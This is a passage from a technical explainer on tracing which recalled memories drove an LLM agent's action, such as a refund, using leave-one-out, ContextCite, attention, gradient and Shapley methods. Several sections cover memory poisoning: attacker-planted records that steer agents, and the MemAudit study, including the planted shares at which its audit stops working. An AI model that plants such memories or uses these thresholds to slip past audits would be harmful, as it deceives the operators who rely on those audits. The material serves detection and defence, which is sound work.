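| "Customer rating 5/5." | 0.55 | 0.0003 | 0.4 | −7.9 | −7.5 |

Removing the rating lowers the refund probability most, yet "Gave full refund" ranks first. Without a customer or any instructions, a refund is very unlikely whichever sentence the model reads, but the word "refund" in the text may make the refund tool slightly more likely. Those small differences in probability become large differences in log-probability, which outweigh the drops from removing sentences. A developer deciding which sentence to edit should look at the two scores separately.

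### How well the sentence scores did

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight agent histories that they constructed. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, both played the agent and computed the scores. In one case, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair after the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. That report has the highest gain, and its highest-scoring sentence says the laptop helped the user earn $800. In another case, an agent moves a delivery from the front door to the garage. The highest-scoring entries are the memory fields for heavy rain and high risk, which it had instructions to act on.

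To compare sentence-level methods, five people independently marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and Qian and colleagues kept those that all five had marked. The combined drop and hold score ranked one of these sentences first 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out scoring. These percentages equal 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference may be only two examples.

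The test also measures agreement with readers rather than effect. When all five people mark a sentence, that shows only that it looks responsible, so a method could score well on this test but miss a harmful memory that looks routine, as in *DriftGuard*'s airline example.

### Removing pieces at random

Leave-one-out scoring needs a pass for every piece of context, which gets expensive when the pieces are sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of passes by removing many pieces at once. Their method has three steps:

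1. Choose random subsets of the context's sentences, each sentence having an even chance of staying in.
2. Score the recorded response with each subset as the context.
3. Fit a simple model that predicts the score from which sentences were present.

The simple model is linear. If $v_j$ is 1 when sentence $j$ is present and 0 when it is absent, then

$$\log \frac{p(a \mid v)}{1 - p(a \mid v)} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

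The weight $w_j$ is the sentence's attribution score. The left-hand side converts a probability between 0 and 1 into an unbounded number, which suits a linear model better.

In the paper's example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the context has 98 sentences and the method uses 32 random removals. Ordinarily, 32 measurements can't determine 98 weights, one for each sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the model with LASSO, which sets most weights to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, as was usually the case in their tests on summaries and question answering. In the Antarctica example, two sentences account for most of the response, and the effect of removing both is close to the sum of their separate effects.

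On three sets of tasks and two small models, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradient and text-similarity scores. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. This is encouraging for finding poisoned memories, although a planted command probably has a stronger and more isolated effect than an old customer rating.

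If each piece is a whole record, the refund agent's five recalled memories form only 32 combinations, so a developer could score them all without the linear model. All 15 candidates would form 32,768 combinations. The linear model then saves a lot of computation, but its estimates can be misleading if the records duplicate or depend on one another.

Random removal also produces contexts that the agent would never encounter. With half the sentences gone, a pronoun may have lost the name it refers to, and the model's probabilities may reflect confusion as well as missing information. *ICE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate explanations, compared deleting text with replacing it with other retrieved text, and found that the choice changed the results. On long film reviews, one Llama model's explanations had a success rate of 71.3% under deletion and 91.8% under replacement. On a task with short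 texts, deletion gave the higher rate, by up to 44 percentage points. Neither method is always safer, so a developer should check that a record's score holds under both.

### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, kept the leave-one-out score but found quicker ways to approximate it. They tested them on questions about supplied documents:

- **Reusing earlier work.** Removing a record leaves the text before it unchanged, so the model can reuse its stored calculations for that text. In theory this halves the work. In practice it made scoring about 1.6 times faster, with almost no change in the results.
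- **Scoring groups first.** The program removes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the largest effects and scores the sentences only in these. A paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- **Using a smaller model.** The scores of a model with 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 with those of a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.88.
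- **Shortlisting.** The small model picks the likely sources, and the large model scores only those. A shortlist of ten included 85% of the sources that stood out in the large model's own scores.

Combinations of these shortcuts could make scoring more than 300 times faster. They have the same blind spots as leave-one-out, such as redundancy. Grouping adds another, because opposite effects within a group can cancel, and the program would then discard those records without scoring them individually. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) is more theoretical and examines how many calls to the model guarantee a good approximation of all leave-one-out scores at once.

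### Attention to recalled memories

A developer with access to the model's parameters can estimate a record's influence without removing it. Most current language models use attention, which assigns a weight to each earlier token and mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Each layer has many attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights. The developer can score a record in a single pass through the model by adding up the attention weights on its tokens just before the agent acts.

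How well this works depends on the model and the choice of heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged over all heads and got results close to ContextCite's with Llama-3-8B but poor ones with Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that learns how much each head's weights should count by trying to predict the effects of removing text. Its results were comparable in quality to those of methods that need far more computation. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports tracing outputs to malicious text in long contexts more accurately and quickly than earlier methods.

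In *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured attention to an agent's recalled memories. They collected examples where they knew which part of a past episode should support the next step, and selected the five attention heads in each model that attended most to that part. Then they divided each recalled episode into its steps and recorded how strongly those heads attended to each step before each of the agent's actions.

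Two experiments support the choice of heads and the scores:

- In simulated household and science tasks, disabling the top heads removed most of the benefit of having a memory. Disabling random heads had little effect.
- Removing the 20% of steps with the highest attention clearly lowered performance, while removing the 20% with the lowest attention barely changed it.

This is better evidence than agreement with human readers, because the experimenters changed the memory and measured the result. But they measured average task performance over many runs, which doesn't show that the most-attended step caused a particular action.

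Hong and colleagues' own cases show that strong attention to a memory does not mean the memory helped. In one, the agent had to heat a mug and attended strongly to a step that described heating, but it opened the microwave instead. They attribute the error to misleading wording in that step and call the pattern "attended but wrong". The attention score identified the text involved, but it would have been the same if the step had led to the right action. In another case, the agent needed a remembered step about putting bread on a countertop, but gave it little attention and went elsewhere.

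They used these patterns to guide a language model in rewriting the memories, and kept a rewrite only if the task succeeded on a second attempt. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the success rate on the household tasks rose from 70.9% with the raw episodes to 81.3%. Some of that gain may come from rewriting and retesting rather than from attention.

Text length can also distort the scores. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) found that an agent's prompt received most of the attention when the agent chose an action because the prompt was long, not because its individual tokens were more informative. Hong and colleagues leave long observations out of their scores but add up the weights on all the remaining tokens, so a wordy step still has an advantage. In the refund case, a 300-word record of a routine enquiry could outscore the eight words of episode 2207.

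A high weight does not necessarily mean a large effect either, since a model can attend to a token whose information makes no difference to what follows. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) cites work going back to 2019 that found raw attention weights do not always reflect a model's decisions. An attention score also has no sign, so a record that discouraged the refund could score as highly as one that prompted it.

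### Gradients and sensitivity

A gradient measures how fast the probability of the action changes when the numbers that represent a token change slightly. After the model has scored the action, one backward pass through its layers gives the gradient for every token in the context. A developer can add up the sizes of these gradients for the tokens in each record.

However, a gradient measures the effect of slight changes, so it may poorly predict the effect of removing a record. If the context already makes a refund almost certain, small changes to a record may have no visible effect, even though deleting the record would make the refund less likely. Gradients also need a lot of computer memory. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, the gradient method ran out of memory on the longer cases.

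In the newest comparisons, plain gradients mostly do worse than more elaborate methods. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), changing the tokens with the highest gradient scores fixed 58 of 60 failures, some of them from an agent benchmark called GAIA2. Two versions of relevance propagation, which divides the model's output score among its inputs layer by layer, fixed all 60. That gap is small, but the gradient scores were also spread more thinly over the text. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that both gradient and attention scores failed to single out the tokens that mattered when the context also held distracting text. The paper is promoting a rival method, but its finding is relevant to recalled memories because a retrieved set tends to contain several similar records.

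Other studies use internal signals for slightly different purposes. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) measures changes in the log-probability of an agent's command using activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) use shifts in a model's internal state to detect memories that no longer fit a new situation. Their method could detect that the old refund record doesn't fit the present case, but it does not estimate how much the record contributed to a refund.

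### When the agent's model is closed

If the shop's agent runs on a commercial model that returns only text, the developer can score the recorded refund with a different model. The small models in *AttriBoT* came from the same family as the large one, but a shop that uses a closed model may not have access to an open model from the same family.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, using GPT-4.1 as the agent and three small open models from other developers to do the scoring. Their benchmark starts from a specific question about an action, because different parts of the same action can have different sources. When an agent cancels a flight, the airline's policy may explain the cancellation while the customer's message supplies the reservation number. Similarly, a reviewer could ask why there was a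 refund or where the amount of €40 came from.

The paper's own method rewrites the action without the part being examined and computes gradients for the choice between the two versions. It then gives more weight to text that resembles the question. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled source first across 1,041 questions.

| Method | Average passes | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
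|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64 | 42.4% | 37.6% | 36.9% |
| Leave-one-out | 41 | 45.2% | 32.5% | 34.3% |
| PrefixDelta | 41 | 25.9% | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| Gradients plus the question | 3 | 37.8% | 57.3% | 53.5% |

The choice of scoring model matters. Leave-one-out found the source in 45.2% of cases with one model and 32.5% with another, although the agent's actions were the same. Judging by its name and the computation it requires, PrefixDelta appears to resemble Qian and colleagues' gain. If so, PrefixDelta's results are evidence against using that gain with a small substitute model.

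A combined system that used all three small models and asked a language model to settle disagreements reached 64.5%. The best of the leading commercial models reached 60.4% just by reading the transcript, well above leave-one-out. This suggests that scoring well on the benchmark depends largely on finding the text that reads like the source. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues distinguish their traces from a causal account of what happened inside the agent's model. Leave-one-out may therefore measure influence better than its position in the table implies, but that would be influence on the small model rather than the agent's.

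That difference could matter for the refund. If training had made GPT-4.1 accommodating but not the substitute, the substitute might be likely to give a refund only with the old ratings, while the real agent would be likely to give one without them. A developer can still use the scores to choose three of the 15 records, then replay the real agent with each one removed in turn.

The cheapest option needs no model at all. Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, describe a memory system that raises a record's retrieval priority when the record seems to have helped with an answer. Its standard score is the share of the record's words that also appear in the answer:

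$$\tau_i = \frac{|\text{words in the answer} \cap \text{words in record } i|}{|\text{words in record } i|}$$

The leave-one-out score takes about ten times as long to compute as the word-overlap score. For each of 1,905 LoCoMo questions, each method's scores were averaged over the five retrieved memories. The correlation between this average and retrieval of the right evidence was 0.447 for word overlap and 0.493 for leave-one-out.

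Neither figure measures influence on an action. The average doesn't show which of the five memories scored high, and the outcome is whether the search found the right evidence, not whether that evidence changed the answer. The word-overlap score does help a little with the system's actual purpose. Together with a bonus for rarely retrieved memories and a check on the model's confidence, it raised the share of evidence retrieved by 1.5 percentage points.

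Anand and colleagues acknowledge that word overlap can miss paraphrases, numbers and short pieces of evidence. In the refund case, it would rank a harmless shipping note above episode 2207. The logged action, "refund of €40 on order 5519", contains only one of the episode's eight words, "refund", so the episode would score 0.125. The action contains two of the four words in the shipping note, "Order 5519 left Monday", so the note would score 0.5.

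## Memories that duplicate or depend on each other

Removing one record at a time can mislead when records duplicate or depend on each other. Suppose two of the recalled records, A and B, each describe a late parcel, a full refund and a happy customer. The middle column below gives made-up refund probabilities for this case. In the last column, A still describes a well-rated refund, but B is a note that refunds under €50 need no approval, and the agent gives extra refunds only when it has read both.

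| Records in the context | Either record is enough | The agent needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A only | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| B only | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the first case, removing A alone lowers the refund probability from 0.90 to 0.85, an influence of 0.05. Removing B alone has the same effect, but removing both records lowers the probability by 0.75. A developer would need about 940 runs in each condition to reliably detect an influence of 0.05.

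In the second case, removing either record lowers the probability by 0.75, so each appears to account for the whole effect. The two figures add up to 1.50, although no probability can change by more than 1. They are still useful for fixing the problem, because correcting either record would stop the extra refunds, whereas in the first case the developer has to correct both.

*MeClear* (2026) describes a method for clearing harmful memories from agents and includes a proof that removing a harmful record may have no effect if another record duplicates it. The method therefore treats a near-zero effect from a single removal as inconclusive.

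### The Shapley value

A common remedy is the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a group's gains among its members. A developer adds the records to the context one at a time, notes how much each one changes the refund probability, and averages each record's changes over every possible order. In the first case, A adds 0.70 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its value is 0.375. B also gets 0.375, and together they account for the full 0.75.

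For $n$ records, let $N$ be the whole set and $v(S)$ the refund probability when the context holds only the records in $S$. The Shapley value of record $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the records in $S$ come before $i$. As Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, explain, this is the only rule with four properties:

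- The values add up to the effect of the whole set.
- Two records that always contribute equally get equal values.
- A record that never changes anything gets zero.
- If someone adds two measures of the outcome together, the values add too.

In the second case, A adds nothing if it comes first and 0.75 if it comes second, which again averages to 0.375. The Shapley values are therefore the same in both cases, although the first requires fixing two records and the second only one.

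A formula that Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, takes from earlier work shows how this happens. It splits the outcome into what each record adds by itself and what the pair adds jointly:

$$\theta_{AB} = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset), \qquad \varphi_A = \theta_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_{AB}$$

In the first case, A adds 0.70 by itself and the joint term is −0.65, because the second record duplicates most of the first one's effect. In the second case, A adds nothing by itself and the joint term is 0.75. By definition, each record receives half of the joint term. A developer planning a repair should therefore look at the joint term, which is negative for duplicates and positive for records that depend on each other.

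### Cheaper estimates

An exact calculation needs the refund probability for all $2^n$ combinations of records. At 100 replays per combination, the five recalled records would take 3,200 runs and the 15 candidates about 3.3 million. Researchers have several ways to avoid testing every combination:

- **Sampling orders.** The developer averages over some random orders instead of all of them. Patel and colleagues describe a version that pairs each order with its reverse to reduce the random error.
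- **Sampling by size.** Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemLens*, group the combinations by how many memories they contain and sample from each group, so the cost grows only in proportion to the number of memories.
- **Fitting a linear model.** KernelSHAP resembles ContextCite but gives more weight to the smallest and largest combinations. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, use a variant with at most ten combinations per document, which would mean 150 for the 15 candidate records.

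Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested such estimates on three small open models. They gave each model 100 questions from a standard set, with ten documents per question. The score was the probability the model assigned to its original answer. For each group size from two to five, they tried removing every possible group of documents to find which removal lowered the score most. The table shows how much of that group appeared among each method's top-ranked documents.

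| Method | Combinations scored per question | Share of the most influential group found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1,024 | 70–80% |
| KernelSHAP | 32 | 67–75% |
| ContextCite | 32 | 65–73% |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 52–62% |

For groups of five, leave-one-out found about 60% of the group, little better than the half that picking documents at random would find. The two linear methods did nearly as well as exact Shapley values with about 3% of the scoring, but even exact Shapley values missed at least a fifth of the group. One reason is that a ranking of single documents doesn't show which documents should go together. Nematov and colleagues also blame dependencies between the documents.

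They then invented questions for which they knew how the documents were related. When two near-duplicates each contained the answer, the first one scored higher, and swapping their order swapped the scores. They call this position bias. But in their printed example, the model also copied the wording of whichever document came first, and the score measures support for that exact wording. The higher score may therefore correctly identify the text the model used. Scoring only the name of the refund tool would remove the effect of wording, but not any real effect of position.

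When a question needed two documents, every method gave a higher score to the one that stated the answer. For example, one question asks for the salary of a planet's most popular actor. The first document identifies the actor, and the second gives her name and salary. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods score the first document too low. However, the second contains nearly every word of the answer, so a model could guess correctly from it alone, and it may deserve the higher score. In the refund case, the record "Gave full refund" could similarly score higher than the approval rule that made the refund possible.

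Patel and colleagues avoid rerunning the model. Another language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. On each point, a set of sources scores as high as its best source, which makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. If two sources support a point at 0.9 and 0.6, they share the first 0.6 equally and the stronger one also gets the remaining 0.3, so their values are 0.6 and 0.3. On one set of questions, the method agreed well with human labels of the relevant sources and used 5.4% as many tokens as the full calculation. However, it measures how well each source supports the answer rather than how much the source influenced it.

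### Why a fair share is not a cause

Shapley values are a way to divide a total fairly, and Patel and colleagues want to use them so that search engines that write answers can pay the publishers whose pages they used. The finance manager is asking about causes, and in the first refund case no change to the context alters the refund probability by 0.375, which is A's Shapley value. Adding A to a context without B raises the probability by 0.70, removing A from the full context lowers it by 0.05, and removing both records lowers it by 0.75. The Shapley value averages 0.70 and 0.05, but the 0.70 comes from a context that the agent did not have when it gave the refund.

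The choice of average is also a convention. *MemTrial* (2026) mentions a second classic rule, the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every combination of the other records. Suppose the context holds three copies of a refund record, and any one of them raises the refund probability from 0.15 to 0.90. Each copy has a Shapley value of 0.25. Its Banzhaf value is 0.1875, because it changes the probability only when both other copies are absent, which is one of four possible combinations. The agent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either value. Adding a fourth copy would lower both, even though the first three records stayed the same.

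A reviewer can avoid the convention by reporting the probabilities themselves. In the first case, the refund rate was 0.90 with both records, 0.85 with either one alone and 0.15 with neither. When both records were present, at least 75 of every 90 refunds (83%) depended on the pair, and between 6% and 17% depended on A in particular.

The Shapley value is still useful for finding records that simpler tests miss. Suppose A and B are duplicate refund records, and either one leads to a refund only if C, the approval rule, is in the context. Removing A changes nothing because B remains. Adding A to an empty memory block also changes nothing because C is missing. Both tests therefore suggest that A and B have no effect, but their Shapley values are 0.125 each, and C's is 0.50. A developer who saw those values would know to test A and B together.

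Shapley values can mislead a system that uses them to decide which memories to keep. MemLens stores only memories whose value passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, a system that valued the three copies at 0.25 each would discard them all and lose the content. Wei and colleagues reduce this risk by merging very similar memories. They also calculate values from a judge's ratings of a small substitute model's answers, not the agent's answers.

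Old logs can't replace these experiments. Behnam proves that if every search returns the same number of records, comparing past outcomes across different sets of retrieved records can't determine any record's Shapley value. Suppose the agent retrieves two of four records in each episode and succeeds 70% of the time with every pair. The data fit both a baseline of 0.50 with each record adding 0.10 and a baseline of 0.30 with each record adding 0.20, and more episodes with two records each can't show which is right.

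If an agent always retrieves two records together, a developer can at best determine their combined value from the log. Behnam checked 14 memory benchmarks under 55 retrieval settings and found no setting in which the value of even one record could be determined. Replay avoids the problem because the developer chooses which records go into each context.

### Testing an audit on planted memories

Nobody knows for certain which records shaped an ordinary decision, so it is hard to check whether a tracing method is right. Planting harmful records makes this easier because the experimenters know which ones they planted. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose stores contained misleading records that an attacker had introduced through ordinary use. These records led one agent to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and another to buy a product the attacker had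 chosen.

The audit looks for the harmful records after the damage, without knowing which ones the attacker planted:

1. It collects the runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.
2. It removes each recalled record in turn, runs the agent again and scores 1 if the harm stops and 0 if it continues. It adds up each record's scores over all the runs.
3. It compares every record in the store with others of similar meaning. A small language model judges whether they contradict each other, and contradictions with closer neighbours count for more.
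4. It puts both scores on a common scale, combines them and deletes the highest-ranked records together.

The combined score is

$$\text{suspicion}(m) = 0.6 \times \text{replay score}(m) + 0.4 \times \text{contradiction score}(m)$$

The contradiction score is meant to cover cases that replay misses. If two planted records each lead to the same wrong answer, both have a replay score of 0, but each may still contradict the genuine records around it.

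The table shows how often the attack succeeded before and after the deletions. Planted records made up 20% of the store for the questions and 15% for the shopping task. For comparison, the fourth column shows the result of deleting the records that the search had returned most often, in the same number as the full audit deleted.

| Task | Model | Before | Most retrieved deleted | Replay score only | Contradiction score only | Full audit |
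|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 67.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 52.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions | DeepSeek | 70.0% | 73.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 83.3% | 69.2% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 77.2% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Shopping | DeepSeek | 80.0% | 66.2% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

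Deleting the most retrieved records helped little, so the retrieval log was a poor guide to which records caused the harm. Replay alone cut attack success by between a third and three-fifths, which is good evidence that removal experiments find harmful records, but many attacks still succeeded. Redundancy among the planted records would explain this, but Tan and colleagues did not test that by removing records in groups.

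The near-perfect results in the last column depend on the weight of 0.6. With weights of 0.4 or 0.8, the attack still succeeded between 19% and 40% of the time. The paper doesn't describe using separate tasks to choose the weight, so a developer with a different memory store can't assume 0.6 is right.

The audit also fails suddenly as the number of planted records grows:

| Task | Planted share of the store | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek |
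|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions | 25% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Questions | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Shopping | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shopping | 24% | 86.7% | 80% | 86.7% |
| Shopping | 63% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |

In a store with 80 genuine records, raising the planted share from 20% to 25% means going from 20 planted records to about 27. Tan and colleagues attribute the failure to redundancy. Once there are enough planted records, removing one leaves others that support the same harmful action, and they agree with one another, so they no longer stand out as contradictions. This explanation is plausible, and it would make both halves of the score ineffective. A deletion list too short for the extra records could have the same effect, and the paper does not state how many records the audit deleted. For heavily contaminated stores, Tan and colleagues suggest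 restoring an earlier version or cleaning the whole store.

For DeepSeek with 20% of the store planted, attack success on the questions after the audit is 10% in the first table and 0% in the second. The paper does not explain the difference.

Other features of the test probably make the results look better than they would be in practice. Tan and colleagues measured the repair on the same tasks that had supplied the harmful runs, so the 0% figures show that the known failures stopped, but not that the planted records would be harmless on new requests. The scoring rule also detects the specific outputs that the attack produces, and a shop would not have such a rule for an attack it had never seen. Tan and colleagues knew which records were planted, but they do not report how many of the deleted records were planted and how many were genuine.

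The contradiction score flags records that disagree with the majority, so it is useful only if the majority is right. It could be harmful in the refund case. Suppose the store holds three well-rated refunds for late parcels and one reprimand against giving such refunds. The reprimand contradicts three neighbours, while each refund record contradicts only one, so the score would rank the reprimand as the most suspicious of the four. Deleting it would probably lead to more refunds.

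### Copies that outlast a deleted memory

The memory system itself creates some duplicates, because a summary can keep an episode's content after the episode is deleted. Removing episode 2207 could leave the agent's actions unchanged if the reflection about refunding late parcels immediately is still in the store.

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Workday, measured how often this happens. The researchers hid random codes in 50 long chat histories and had a program store each history as original text, as key facts or as one-sentence summaries. They then deleted each code in several ways and questioned the agent to see whether it could still repeat the code. The table shows the share of cases in which it could.

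| What the deletion changed | Gemma 3 12B, original text | Gemma 3 12B, key facts | GPT-4o-mini, original text | GPT-4o-mini, key facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% | 70% | 20% |
| The original records only | 0% | 21% | 0% | 22% |
| The original records and the summaries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With key facts, the agent could repeat the code in only about a fifth of cases before any deletion, and deleting the original record did not reduce that share. The other 80% or so are not evidence that deletion works, because the summaries in those cases seem to have left the code out already. Every method that also changed the summaries brought the rate to zero, whether it rewrote them from the cleaned text, removed the code from them or replaced the code with a marker.

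An ordinary lesson probably survives summarising more often than a random code. Chen and colleagues found that after summarising, the agent's recall of exact strings fell, while its recall of facts that a summary can paraphrase hardly changed. Their deletion test detects only exact copies of the code, so it would miss a paraphrased lesson such as "customers like quick refunds". They leave testing for copies in caches to later work.

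For a removal experiment, the developer can use provenance records to find the summaries that drew on episode 2207. Leaving the reflection in place tests only the effect of the episode's own text. Deleting the reflection as well removes the contributions of episodes 2215 and 2391, so a fall in refunds might be due to their loss. The developer can instead regenerate the reflection from those two episodes, which comes closest to a store that never held episode 2207. The summarising model might word the new version differently by chance, so the developer should generate several versions and replay the refund with each.

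## Randomising retrieval to measure effects across many tasks

A replay starts from one recorded state, so it measures episode 2207's effect on one decision. A developer deciding whether to keep the episode needs to know its average effect, because the search may return it in hundreds of other conversations. The average effect is how much the refund rate changes across all those conversations when the agent sees the episode. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) similarly distinguishes singular causation, which concerns one particular event, from the general tendency of one type of event to produce another.

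Thousands of logged conversations don't by themselves give a shop this average, because the customer's message affects both which records the search returns and how likely a refund was anyway. Many records also never appear in the search results.

### Confounding in retrieval logs

Suppose a log covers 200 conversations, half about lost parcels and half about routine enquiries. The agent gives a refund in 80% of the lost-parcel conversations and 20% of the routine ones, whatever it recalls. Episode 2207 describes a lost parcel, so the search returns it mostly in the lost-parcel conversations.

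| | Refunds with episode 2207 | Refunds without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost parcel | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 |
| Routine enquiry | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| All conversations | 74 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

The episode appears from the bottom row to add 48 refunds per 100 conversations, but it has no effect. This is confounding, because the customer's problem leads to both the retrieval and the refund. Comparing conversations within each row removes the confounding here, but only because the log separates the two kinds of customer. A real log may not record everything that makes a refund likely.

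Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, simulated how far confounding can distort a memory's score when the score is based on logs. The score was the success rate of tasks in which the search returned the memory. With 100 memories of known usefulness and a search that picked among them at random, the rank correlation between score and usefulness was 0.89 after 10,000 tasks. Simsek then made 30 useful memories appear only on hard tasks, where success was rare. The correlation fell to −0.33, so the score tended to rank useful memories below less useful ones. Counting only the hard tasks raised the correlation to just 0.14.

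Another problem is that scores can't distinguish between memories that are always retrieved together. A very useful memory and a nearly useless one both scored about 0.49 when the simulated search always returned them as a pair. Their scores separated clearly only when the search returned one without the other in at least 30% of tasks, a threshold that Simsek warns is specific to the simulation.

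The score can still be useful for maintenance. In a test with real text and an ordinary search by meaning, an outdated memory's score fell to 0.17, while the other three memories that Simsek tracked ended between 0.73 and 0.77. But one of those three didn't help with the task and still scored as well as the useful memory it resembled.

More logs of the same kind would not fix the refund example, for a reason that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, set out. Let $\mu$ be the average outcome when the search returns a memory. Let $v^1$ be the average if the system put the memory into every context, and $v^0$ the average if it kept the memory out. The memory's effect is $v^1 - v^0$, and the gap between the logged average and the effect is

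$$\mu - (v^1 - v^0) = v^0 + (\mu - v^1)$$

The first term on the right is what would have happened anyway, and the second is the distortion from the kinds of task and the other memories that tend to accompany this one. In the refund example, $\mu$ is 0.74 and $v^1$ and $v^0$ are both 0.50, so the effect is zero and the gap is 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74. A larger log would make the estimate of 0.74 more precise but would not shrink the gap.

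Showing the agent more of its neglected memories does not by itself reveal which ones help. Yang and colleagues studied MemRL, a system that raises a memory's score when a task succeeds. By the end of a test on operating-system tasks, 44.9% of its memories had never had their score updated. A common remedy is a bonus for memories that the search has rarely returned. Anand and colleagues use one because frequently retrieved memories get more chances to receive credit. When Yang and colleagues added such a bonus to MemRL and planted some useless memories, the average number of undeserved score increases rose from 3.7 to 7.2, and the success rate fell from 79.2% to 78.4%. The bonus put more memories into the context, but MemRL still credited each one for the result of the whole task and did not compare that result with a run without the memory.

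Coding agents provide some evidence that success on a task is a poor guide to whether the recalled memories helped. Xu and colleagues found 71 runs in which an agent with memory solved a task that it had failed in all four runs without memory. Their judge found that the agent had made helpful use of a memory in only 6 of them. Scoring memories by task success would also credit whatever the search had returned in the other 65.

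### Records that the search never returns

*UpliftMem* (2026) notes that a system directly learns the outcome only for the sets of memories it has run. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, worked out what this means for a single memory. They split the effect of having memory $m$ in the store, for a query $q$, into two factors:

$$U(m \mid q) = P(m \in R \mid q) \times U_R(m \mid q)$$

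$P(m \in R \mid q)$ is the probability that the search returns memory $m$. $U_R(m \mid q)$ is the change in the expected outcome when $m$ replaces another memory in the context. If the search returns episode 2207 with probability 0.2, and the episode then raises the refund rate by 0.35, keeping it in the store raises the rate by 0.07.

If the search never returns a record, the product is zero whatever the second factor is, and adding or deleting the record changes nothing. That zero is correct for the recorded action, as the earlier inference from a complete log established, but it doesn't measure how the record would affect the agent if the agent saw it. Suppose the store holds a reprimand for over-refunding that the search ranks 23rd, too low to be returned. The reprimand didn't influence the disputed refund, but the agent might not have issued the refund if it had seen the reprimand.

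Measuring the second factor requires what statisticians call positivity. Each memory must have some chance of entering the context. It must also have some chance of staying out, because otherwise there is nothing to compare it with:

$$0 < P(m \in R \mid q) < 1$$

Randomly deleting other records is very unlikely to bring a low-ranked one into the context. If the context has six slots and each record has a 10% chance of deletion, the reprimand gets in only when at least 17 of the 22 records above it are deleted, which has a probability below one in 100 million.

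Behnam and Wang measured how often the search fails to return memories that are labelled in a benchmark as required to answer a question. They used questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, that require several pieces of evidence. The search never returned 61 of the 113 required memories, or 54%, even when Behnam and Wang repeatedly deleted a random selection of other memories. On LoCoMo the figure was 67%. In Mem0, which returned 20 memories per search instead of six, it was about 28%. Returning more memories per search would be an inefficient remedy, because Mem0 would have to return 138 of the roughly 291 memories in its store to include half of the required memories it had missed.

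### Filling some slots at random

Causal Memory Policy gives the neglected memories a chance by taking some slots away from the search:

1. The developer chooses a pool of memories to test.
2. The search fills most of the memory slots in each context, and the program reserves the rest.
3. The program fills the reserved slots with memories drawn at random from the pool, ignoring the query. A schedule gives every memory almost the same number of turns.
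4. The program logs which memories were in each context and how the task ended.
5. For each memory, the developer compares the average outcome with it in the context and without it.

If a memory was in the context $n_m$ times out of $T$, and $Y_t$ is the outcome of run $t$, the estimate is a difference of two averages:

$$\hat{U}_R(m) = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{t:\, m \in R_t} Y_t \;-\; \frac{1}{T - n_m}\sum_{t:\, m \notin R_t} Y_t$$

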